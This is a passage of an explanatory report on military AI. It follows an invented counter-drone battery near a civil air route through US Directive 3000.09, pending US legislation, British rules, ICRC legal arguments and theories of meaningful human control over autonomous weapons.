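# Military AI: what to expect of a system, where to use it, and which decisions to leave to human operators

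## The three decisions, and an example to follow through them

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to do work that would otherwise require a person's perception or judgment. Much of this is office work, such as translating documents, scheduling repairs, and planning supply runs. The arguments are mostly about software used close to the use of force, such as software that recognises targets for a drone, aims an air defence gun, or sifts intelligence reports and proposes what to strike. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande say that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and they describe automatic target recognition there as routine.

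An armed force has to make three decisions before it deploys such a system. The first is what to expect of the system. The force needs a written, testable statement of what the system will do, how often it may fail, and what it does when it cannot handle a situation. This report calls that statement the expected behaviour. The second decision is where and when to use the system. The force sets an operating envelope, which is the targets, place, time, environment and scale for which it approves use. The third is who holds decision authority, the right to make a given decision. The holder can be a machine, a commander or an edge operator. An edge operator is the person who runs the system or fights beside it, nearest the action and often far from headquarters.

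### A battery beside an air route

In an invented example, an air force guards one of its bases with a counter-drone battery, which consists of a radar, a camera, a weapon, and software that connects them. The battery detects small drones at 5 km, and the drones fly at 50 metres a second, so a drone heading straight for the base arrives 100 seconds after the radar first detects it. The drone gets 50 metres closer for every second that anyone spends thinking. The crew can choose whether the software only identifies an object, also recommends a shot, or fires by itself.

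A civil air route runs close to the base. Light aircraft and helicopters also fly at fifty metres a second (180 km/h), so the crew cannot identify an aircraft by speed alone. The battery can mistakenly let a drone through to the parked aircraft and the people working on them, or it can mistakenly shoot at an air ambulance. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy usually known as Directive 3000.09, calls shooting at the air ambulance an "unintended engagement". The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the force's own rules and the commander's intent allow.

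Real bases face both dangers. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a surge of unauthorised drone flights over US bases. She also reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". At about the same time, federal agencies agreed to act against such drones without compromising civilian safety. Hegseth's order draws attention to the risk of waiting, but a crew beside an air route also has to consider the risk of firing too soon.

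### From detection to assessment

Soldiers call the use of a weapon against one target an engagement. The U.S. Army's targeting manual divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) put these steps under dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for ordinary planning. A drone at 5 km is such a target. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, an extract from a commercial handbook, applies the steps to defence against drones. At the battery, they would run roughly as follows.

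1. Find. A sensor picks something up. The smaller the drone and the lower it flies, the harder this is. Software enters at once, because something has to separate a drone's faint echo from birds and ground clutter.
2. Fix. In air defence this means identifying the object. It is an especially awkward step in peacetime, since so many private owners now fly drones for fun. An image classifier can propose "small drone" or "light aircraft" and attach a confidence score.
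3. Track. The system follows the object, which operators now call a track. Its path so far and its present behaviour show how urgent it is. Software can rank the tracks and assign each one to a weapon.
4. Target. Somebody checks the identification a last time, applies the law and the rules of engagement (the force's orders on when it may fire), and approves the shot. Software can recommend the approval, or a force can let it stand in for the approval altogether.
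5. Engage. The weapon receives the order and fires. Software can aim, choose the moment and pull the trigger.
6. Assess. The crew works out whether the shot succeeded, and then gives the all-clear, fires again or warns the base. If software wrongly reports a hit, the drone gets through. If it wrongly reports a miss, the battery sends a second shot into the air beside a civil route.

An error at one step of this chain affects the steps after it. When an operator approves shots at the "target" step, software may already have found, named and ranked the object. If the name is wrong, the ranking and the recommendation will be wrong in the same direction. Keeping a person at the fourth step therefore doesn't determine how much of the first three that person can see.

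### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2012 version of the department's directive used the phrase "human operator" in this definition and that the 2023 version dropped the word "human". This changes little because the 2023 version also defines an operator as a person.

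The key word in that definition is "select". A semi-autonomous weapon may find a target, follow it, time the shot and home in, so long as an operator has chosen that target. The Department of Defense lets the operator choose a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but choosing a type of target does not count. A crew that tells the battery to shoot the six drones now coming in from the north has selected its targets. If the crew instead tells it to shoot any small drone that appears tonight, the battery is selecting the targets itself and operates as an autonomous weapon for the rest of the night.

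A decision support system is software that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that commanders are most interested in such software at the operational level of war (between individual fights and overall strategy), where they must combine a lot of information quickly and lives depend on the result. Decision support software cannot fire a weapon itself, and the Pentagon's directive applies only to weapon systems.

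People still disagree about whether that boundary is in the right place. Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that, once activated, can select targets and direct force against them, because they think the lethal choice happens in that software and not in the munition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update, though he also starts by complaining that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The battery shows why the boundary is hard to maintain. While it only makes recommendations, it is decision support connected to a gun. It becomes an autonomous weapon when the crew turns a switch and lets it fire, even though the radar, the classifier and the classifier's mistakes stay the same.

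People in the field also distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve each action, from a human on the loop, who watches and can stop the action. If the operator does nothing, a battery with a human in the loop holds its fire and lets a real drone reach the base, while a battery with a human on the loop fires even if the track is the air ambulance. The directive's glossary contains neither phrase. Its nearest equivalent to "on the loop" is an "operator-supervised" weapon, which must be designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Engineers make finer distinctions, which they call levels of automation.

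Staffing is one reason forces want to move people from the first position to the second. Bondar and Mande find that a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, takes three to six people: the pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload, and a commander to make the decision. At that rate, a force with hundreds of drones runs out of people. The battery has the same problem when defending against drones that come in large groups.

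### How the decisions depend on each other

Suppose the base commander lets the battery fire by itself only at objects below 300 metres, because the airliners on the route fly far higher. The limit excludes the airliners, but the force also needs to know how the battery behaves below 300 metres. If the testers flew plenty of drones but never a helicopter at 200 metres, nobody has checked how the battery would respond to one. This problem is called context shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail when the difference is meaningful.

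The dependence also runs the other way, because a failure rate means little until we know where it applies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on AI in national security, defines reliability as a system's ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Suppose tests show that the battery mistakes one light aircraft in 1,000 for a drone. With the same software, a base beside a route that carries 200 light aircraft a day would see a false identification every five days on average, while a base beside a route that carries two a day would see one every 500 days. A commander might accept even one every five days if an operator has to approve each shot and can be relied on to spot the mistake, but could hardly accept it if the battery fires by itself.

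Who can hold decision authority depends on the time available. Suppose that confirming a track and identifying it takes 30 seconds. The drone is then 3.5 km away, with 70 seconds left to fly. A duty commander at headquarters could still make the decision if the call took a minute, though by then the drone would be 500 metres from the base. If ten drones arrive together and one person has to judge them in turn, that person has only seven seconds for each, which leaves no time to call headquarters. The authority then has to be held at the battery, by the operator or by the machine.

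Seven seconds may be enough for an operator who already understands the situation, but it is useless to one whose screen shows only the word "drone". *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) gives the example of a soldier driving one truck in a partly unmanned convoy, who needs to know what the system will do when it encounters an obstacle. Similarly, the battery's crew needs to know whether the software will hold fire, prompt the operator, or continue with the radar alone if fog blinds the camera. The statement of expected behaviour should include this, and an operator who has never learned it cannot sensibly supervise the machine.

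Konaev and colleagues describe the aim as calibration, meaning that the user's trust matches what the technology can do. Crews that trust a capable system too little leave it unused or waste time double-checking it, while crews that trust a limited one too much rely on it where they shouldn't. When this over-reliance persists despite contrary evidence, it is usually called automation bias. Because the crew's habits affect the results in both cases, CSET treats the people and the machine as a single system, with its own capabilities and limits in a given context. Testing the battery's classifier alone therefore measures only part of the system a force will deploy.

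Someone also needs the authority to shrink the envelope when conditions change. Air traffic control may reroute civil flights over the base because of a storm, and a limit that made sense in the morning then puts those flights at risk from the battery. For decision support, CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context of use and prepare their forces to adjust the software's settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. The White House memorandum uses a related term, controllability, for the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. At the battery, this means that a named person hears about the rerouted flights, has the authority to switch the weapon from firing to recommending, and can do so before the next track appears.

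### Three views and five questions

There are three competing views of how to settle these matters. One is that people can exercise their judgment in advance, by testing a weapon, reviewing it and limiting its use. On this view, commanders and operators keep what US policy calls "appropriate levels of human judgment" even when nobody approves the individual shot. Many states and campaigns want a stricter standard, meaningful human control, under which people understand and direct each use of force. The view now dominant in Washington is that delay is itself a danger, so forces should adopt AI quickly and put it to any lawful use. As Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations describe the policy, forces should answer for that use through the military chain of command and not to external regulators.

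The views part on five questions:

1. Can a force state and test a system's behaviour before deployment? For the battery, this means knowing how often it will mistake a helicopter for a drone before it has met many helicopters.
2. Do limits on use hold in operation? A 300-metre ceiling is easy to write down, and a commander under attack has every reason to raise it.
3. Do people who approve or supervise catch the machine's mistakes? If the operator accepts every recommendation, requiring an approval protects nobody in the air ambulance.
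4. Which decisions should go to the operator nearest the action? The crew can see the sky over the base, while headquarters may know about flights and friendly drones that the crew does not.
5. Does fast decision support leave commanders a real decision? Software can hand a commander more proposed targets in an hour than anyone could examine, and the commander's signature will look the same whether or not there was time to read them.

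## The case for exercising judgment in advance, through testing, review and limits

When ten drones attack the battery together, one person judging them in turn has seven seconds for each. Supporters of judgment in advance doubt that people make their best decisions about the use of force in that time. Before the attack, engineers have decided what the software will treat as a drone, and testers have measured how often it gets that wrong. Lawyers and officials have decided whether the force may have the weapon, and the base commander has set the ceiling, sector and hours in which it may fire. All of them helped decide what the battery might shoot at, and they did so with test data and while not under attack. If they did that work well, having an operator approve each shot adds little to it and delays the response during a raid.

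Some homing missiles already rely partly on judgment exercised in advance, because they find their target only after launch, when the pilot can no longer approve anything. The Department of Defense still classes them as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The pilot exercises judgment in choosing where and when to launch. An autonomous weapon that searches a wider area for longer needs more of this judgment, because more unintended targets can come into view.

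### What Directive 3000.09 requires of every weapon

The United States made this view its policy in 2012 with Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. Its central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Because the rule includes commanders, the judgment may be that of an officer who told the crew hours earlier to switch the weapon on.

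The Department of Defense then lists what testing, training and doctrine have to establish. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. It must be robust enough to limit the number of failures and the harm they do.

If a weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before it continues. The battery must do this, for example, if it fires an interceptor at a drone and the drone swerves out of the approved sector towards the air route. The rule works well for limits that a machine can measure, such as position, height and time. It works much less well for a limit like "no civil aircraft", because the battery checks that limit with the same classifier that makes the mistakes.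 If the classifier has labelled a civil helicopter as a drone, the software registers no breach and does not stop.

The directive doesn't require perfection. It defines failure broadly, including human error, jamming, decoys and confusion between operator and machine as well as broken parts. But minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the department adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. The directive gives no number for an acceptable level and no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, although one of the department's under secretaries oversees research priorities that include setting such thresholds. Somebody at the battery still has to decide whether one false identification every five days is acceptable.

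Under the policy, the controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will take, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment. Commanders must use the weapon consistently with its design and testing, so a commander who raises the battery's ceiling beyond what the testers tried has broken the policy, even if every shot hits a drone.

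However the department buys the weapon, testers must look for unexpected behaviour, probe the software repeatedly for cyber weaknesses, and confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly on new data. After the first operational tests, the department must keep collecting data and retest changes in case an update has weakened a safety feature. Meeting these requirements does not settle whether any test can establish how a learning system will behave.

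### Which weapons need senior approval

Some weapons also need two rounds of approval, each by three senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design and the plans. They check whether people can exercise judgment over the weapon as the force means to use it, whether the way it selects targets accounts for the risk to everything else nearby, and whether the planned testing is strict enough given the harm an unintended engagement could do.

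Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary as a reviewer, and the reviewers look for demonstrated results. They must verify that the training and controls work, that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and that engineers can correct bad behaviour fast enough. They also check that someone is watching for changes in the environment or data that could cause failures. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

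The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or bases with people in them, against time-critical or saturation attacks, and select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only materiel;
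- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The counter-drone battery fits the second exemption because its operators can step in, it defends a base with people in it, and its targets are drones. No under secretary has to review it, even though it can fire by itself beside a civil air route. It still needs testing, a legal review, and a written record of why it is exempt. There is a sensible reason for the exemption, since a base under attack by many drones has very little time to respond and a fairly small area to defend. But the exemption depends on what the force intends to shoot, and the danger to the air ambulance is that the battery will shoot it by mistake. If the air force left the battery running with nobody able to intervene, or sent it to hunt drones over enemy territory, it would need senior approval.

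The Pentagon's current leaders consider even the ordinary route too slow. Vincent writes that Hegseth's November 2026 memo on counter-drone equipment is an attempt to reform historically lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding such weapons.

A weapon that has passed review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Officials judge which changes are substantial and can ask a working group for advice. This seems a weak point for software that changes often. If engineers retrain a classifier every month, each update may be too small to need a review, yet after two years the weapon may select targets quite differently from the version reviewers approved.

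In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Only the four officials who take part in reviews can request a waiver. The waiver does not cover the testing requirements, so an urgent weapon can skip the senior review but is still supposed to be tested. The directive puts no time limit on a waiver. Section 1061 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to report these waivers to Congress, so someone outside the department at least learns of them.

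The directive excludes mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and any software that is not a weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that handles review requests, defended the cyber exclusion in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) by saying that other policies already cover cyber capabilities. The exclusion of decision-support software matters more here, because a program that proposes a thousand targets a day is never reviewed if people formally choose among those targets. Congress has begun to fill that gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the act orders the department to set up a team to write performance standards and testing procedures for the AI models the department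 uses.

### Whether anyone has used the review

The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems changed the procedure more than the policy. In the Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) describes the core of the directive as unchanged. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a list of ethical principles, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review, and the working group. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that these additions helped by turning a vague review process into one that officials could carry out, without major new limits on development.

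It is hard to tell how many weapons have been reviewed. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review in the seven years since the first directive. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. The department may have built only weapons that fall under the exemptions, as the battery does, or it may have kept its reviews secret. Less innocently, programme offices may have described their weapons so as to stay within the exemptions. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, which is a problem for the case for judgment in advance, because it requires them to trust decisions they can't see.

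The directive was still in force in the summer of 2026. That July, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (Axios, 2026) described "appropriate levels of human judgment" as existing Pentagon policy. Tan, who complained about the directive's definitions the same month, also treated it as the current text.

### From a department's policy to a law

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. The deputy secretary approved the 2023 version, and the same office grants the waivers. In June 2026 several U.S. senators tried to put the rules into law, where the department could not change them alone. Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and a few days later Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*.

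Both bills would allow the United States to have autonomous weapons. The Coons-Reed bill would even make it policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, under continuous and rigorous human oversight. The bills differ from the directive, and from each other, in who must give approval and what is exempt.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill | Kelly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
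| Scope | Weapons only | Weapons and other AI capabilities | Weapons and other AI capabilities |
| Who approves before fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretary for research and engineering, after consulting the vice chairman | The director of operational testing, for weapons that can select and engage targets unsupervised |
| When to look again | When the weapon or its use differs substantially | Every three years | After a significant software update or a change of environment |
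| Supervised defence against saturation attacks | No senior review, but testing duties apply | Outside the review, testing and oversight requirements | No ban on interceptors that have human supervision in their design |
| Ways around | Waiver of the senior review for urgent need | Waiver of the updated legal review; special route for unsupervised weapons | No waiver |

The Coons-Reed bill is looser on defensive weapons than the Pentagon directive it builds on. The directive exempts the battery from senior review but still holds it to the general rule on human judgment and to the testing requirements. The bill would exclude operator-supervised weapons of this kind from its oversight policy, and therefore from its testing section, which covers only systems under that policy. The directive would presumably still apply, but the bill would add very little protection for the air ambulance.

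Coons and Reed also include an exemption that may be the purest example of judgment in advance in any of these texts. The defense secretary could exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if a review found it safer and more reliable for its purpose than the supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees, any one of which could block the exemption within 30 days.

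The Senate Armed Services Committee based the autonomous weapons and military AI sections of its draft fiscal 2027 defense bill largely on the Coons-Reed bill, and added substantial parts of Kelly's. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its use of force, with fail-safes that let them take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its target selection. The draft would also write the Pentagon's existing review into law, set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and give the testing duties to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

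The committee also included a flat ban on using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out.

Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed the reviews and the incident repository as important steps. However, Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, thought important gaps remained in civilian protection.

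None of this is law yet. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text combining its June bill with the one the House passed in July. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* notes that the House version had separate instructions for updating policy on autonomous weapons, so the negotiators may have altered or dropped parts of the Senate's wording. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), does have a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones, which would be directly relevant to batteries like the one in the example.

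### The British rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence also relies on judgment throughout a system's life, but its rules cover more. Its rulebook JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across the ministry's work, so it covers software that recommends targets as well as the weapons that strike them. Project teams have to assess ethical and safety risks from design onwards, and the main defence organisations each appoint a senior officer who answers for the responsible use of AI. This breadth avoids the American problem of a battery that changes category when the crew turns a switch, but it does not settle how much control is enough. The ministry's 2022 policy on AI ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves nearly as much open as the American phrase.

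### Does "appropriate" mean anything?

The most common complaint about Directive 3000.09 is that it does not define "appropriate" in the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association makes this complaint, and Human Rights Watch calls the whole 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Without a definition, it is hard to see how a reviewer could ever find that a weapon falls short of the appropriate level.

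The United States answered the complaint in a 2018 working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation, because the right level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare, and even the function within a single weapon. With the battery, for example, an operator ought to approve the shot at noon, when light aircraft are on the route and the screen shows one slow track, but requiring approval at night, with the airspace closed and ten drones inbound, could lose the base. Supporters of stricter rules seem to accept some of this argument. The House bill that Axios describes would require human oversight, approval or a human in the loop for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, but it exempts missile defence.

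It is still possible to state the level of human judgment required for a particular weapon. The air force could specify that an operator approves every shot while the air route is open, and that the battery may fire by itself below 300 metres once air traffic control has confirmed that the route is closed. Testers could then check the battery's behaviour against that rule, and investigators could check the crew's actions. Under the directive, reviewers verify that a weapon allows appropriate judgment, but they do not have to publish the level they settled on or their reasons. The ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions shows that legislators are willing to fix a level of control when the stakes seem high enough.

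Coons and Reed try, without much success, to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" for weapons. Their bill divides the term into two levels. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they fail, and Level 2 covers those that pose a moderate to high risk. The definition classifies risk but doesn't specify what a person must do at either level, so an official who has placed the battery in Level 2 still doesn't know whether an operator has to approve its shots.

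Kelly's bill goes further by requiring that people be able to understand the context in which the weapon operates, supervise it, and intervene in or end its use of force. Testers can jam the battery's communications and check whether they can still stop it. But the bill requires these features only "to the maximum extent practicable", and supervision, intervention and manual fail-safes only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that operator intervention isn't appropriate for a weapon designed to work without a radio link.

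The incident repository may do more for judgment in advance than a better definition would. People who approve a weapon before use are predicting how it will behave, and they need a way to learn when they were wrong. Kelly would model the repository on aviation safety reporting, protect operators who report concerns from reprisal, and require a report whenever a weapon selects a target against the commander's intent, even if no shot follows. Suppose the battery labels a helicopter as a drone and the operator refuses to fire. A reporting duty would put that error, which might otherwise be known only to the crew, on record for the next commander who has to decide whether the battery can fire by itself.

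## The case for human control over each attack

The laws of war apply to a particular attack, at a particular time and place. People who want human control over each attack argue that somebody therefore has to judge it on its own facts. They point out that testing can show how often the counter-drone battery mistakes a light aircraft for a drone, but not whether it is mistaken about the object now on the screen. Nor does a weapon's approval settle the question, because reviewers approve a type of weapon for a type of use, perhaps years before an attack.

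Some supporters also argue on moral grounds that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however well it does the job. Speakers often make the legal and moral arguments together, but the two lead to different rules. An autonomous weapon is acceptable under the legal argument if its user can ensure that it strikes only lawful targets, whereas supporters of the moral argument would ban a weapon that selects people as targets even if it never made a mistake.

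### What the law requires a person to judge

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes the legal argument most fully in its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC is a neutral organisation that helps victims of war and promotes the laws of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law. Those laws apply only in armed conflict, so we will assume from here on that the country that owns the battery is at war.

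The argument depends on three rules. The first is distinction, under which a force may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object's status can change within hours, and a person's within seconds. A civilian truck becomes a military objective when the enemy uses it to carry troops to the front, and stops being one when that use ends. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. States also disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk.

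The second rule, proportionality, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both depend on the circumstances at the time of the attack. If the battery hits a drone above an empty runway, the wreckage harms nobody, but above a village on market day it could kill several people. An official who approved the battery two years earlier could not have weighed those deaths against the value of stopping that drone.

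The third rule, precaution, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC infers that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own, which contradicts the strongest form of the case for judgment in advance. It also rejects a weapon's speed as an excuse. If a commander could feasibly have used a slower weapon that let someone step in and spare civilians, the law may have required the commander to use it.

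Autonomous weapons make all three judgments harder because they compare sensor readings with a target profile, a general description such as a shape, a speed or a radar signature. The user doesn't choose which object will match the profile, and probably won't know when or where a match will occur.

### When the person has to judge

Some scholars think a person must approve every shot. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) reports that O'Connell and Asaro both insist on a "near-time decision" by an operator to start each attack. Roorda, by contrast, thinks NATO's existing procedures for planning strikes can preserve enough control.

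The ICRC takes a position between these. It counts each time a weapon selects and engages something as a separate attack, but holds that every such attack begins when a person activates the weapon. If the crew switches the battery from recommending shots to firing them, and the battery shoots at ten drones, the crew has launched ten attacks, all of which began when the crew made the switch. Whoever made it must have made sure beforehand that all ten attacks would be lawful, along with any other shot the battery might have taken in that area during that time.

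So the ICRC also relies on judgment in advance, though much closer to the event. An under secretary in Washington cannot make this assessment, but an officer at the base with the day's flight schedule perhaps can, provided that few things can happen after activation. The officer may be able to foresee everything that could set off a battery during twenty minutes with the airspace closed, but nobody could do that for a weapon that searches a city all day.

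This argument depends heavily on what counts as one attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which leaves open whether ten shots in a night are ten attacks or one. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ. A government that treats the whole night's defence as a single attack could make one broader assessment and reasonably argue that it had complied.

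### The moral argument

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven distinguish three ethical objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that machines of the near future won't be able to make the distinctions the laws of war require, though better software could in principle fix this. The second is that such weapons make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a wrongful death, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. The third, which no engineering can meet, is that it is wrong to let a machine control a person's life or death, however advanced the machine is. The Holy See, among others, has taken this position.

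UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* quotes an August 2026 joint statement in which Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, describe the autonomous targeting of humans as a "moral red line". The ICRC (2022) had earlier objected that these weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with sensor, software and machine processes. The underlying idea seems to be that killing someone should at least require another person to decide to kill that particular person.

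Anyone who holds this as a principle has to accept that it would forbid a machine even if the machine killed half as many civilians by mistake as soldiers do, and that more civilians would die as a result. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) disputes the premise, on the grounds that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair objection to the claims used to sell new weapons, but it doesn't support the principle, which was supposed to hold even if the machines were better.

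The moral argument also applies less strongly to the battery than the legal one does. The battery's targets are unmanned. If it shoots down the air ambulance, people die because the software misclassified a helicopter as a drone, not because a machine selected a person to kill. Crewed targets are a harder case. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but it would still allow them against tanks and warships, which have people inside. This distinction has a legal basis, since a tank is easier to identify than a combatant and stays a military objective for longer. But it doesn't resolve the objection of someone who thinks a machine must never decide to kill, because an attack on the tank could kill its crew.

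### From a slogan to two conditions

The British campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group used it to mean that humans, not computers, should remain in control of relevant decisions about lethal operations, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars adopted the phrase but did not agree on what it required.

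In 2015 the American analysts Michael Horowitz, later a Pentagon official, and Paul Scharre were among those who pointed out that "meaningful human control" had no worked-out definition. They also clarified the word "meaningful" with the example of a person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. That person is in the loop but has too little information to control anything.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing theory. They started from work on free will by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, as long as they act from a capacity to respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this argument to actions that people carry out through machines, and arrived at two necessary conditions.

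The first is **tracking**. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. The commander uses the battery to stop drones that threaten the base while sparing everyone else in the air. If a helicopter approaches at the same height and speed as a drone, the battery should hold its fire. A battery that shoots at anything flying at 50 metres a second below 300 metres is tracking speed and height, though it will seem to track the commander's reasons as long as only drones fly that way.

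The second is **tracing**. At least one person who designs or uses the system must have a proper technical and moral understanding of it, so that its actions can be traced to someone who knew what it could do and what that would mean. A battery would fail this if several people contributed to a shot and none of them understood it. For example, the engineer might know that nobody tested the classifier on low-flying helicopters but have never heard of the air route. The base commander might know the route well but believe the classifier is nearly perfect, and the operator might see only the word "drone".

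Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. An operator who approves shots by reflex fails the tracing condition, while a battery that fires by itself in closed airspace could meet both conditions if the officer who switched it on understands the errors it can make. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that delegating a decision to a machine does not in itself remove human responsibility. Campaigners took up "meaningful human control" as a demand against autonomous weapons, but the best-known attempt to define it precisely allows some of these weapons.

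The account leaves open whose reasons the system should track. The commander, the operator and the passengers on the air route have different ones. Counting only the "relevant" moral reasons doesn't settle the question, because someone must still decide whose reasons are relevant. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list that decision among the questions designers still have to answer.

### Turning the conditions into requirements

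Engineers can't build to a philosophical condition, so later work has tried to translate it into terms they can use. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* does this for tracking, using the example of cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties that cover both conditions. Their examples are automated vehicles and hiring software, but the properties also apply fairly easily to the battery.

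- The designers define where the system may operate on moral as well as technical grounds. This is an operating envelope that covers what the battery ought to do as well as what it can do. It can hit a drone above the village, and the envelope has to say whether it should.
- The people and the software have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other. In a car, the danger is that the driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software assumes the driver is. At the battery, an operator might believe that the software is only recommending when someone on the previous shift has left it set to fire.
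- Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. An operator with seven seconds and no view of civil flights has the authority to stop a shot but hardly the ability to know when to. Blaming that operator for the air ambulance would be unfair.
- Records link what the machine does to decisions by people who know they are responsible. For the battery, they would show who set the 300-metre ceiling, who approved the latest classifier, and who turned the switch.

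Testers can check the second and fourth of these fairly easily. The first is the hardest, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that its boundaries will stay blurred because people disagree about morals and software cannot measure much of what matters. They conclude that people must deliberately choose when a system should leave its envelope, but this helps only if someone has time to make that choice.

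### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit and restrict

The ICRC wants a two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons and says explicitly that it does not aim to ban them all. Its position paper sets out what belongs in each tier.

It would prohibit two kinds of weapon outright:

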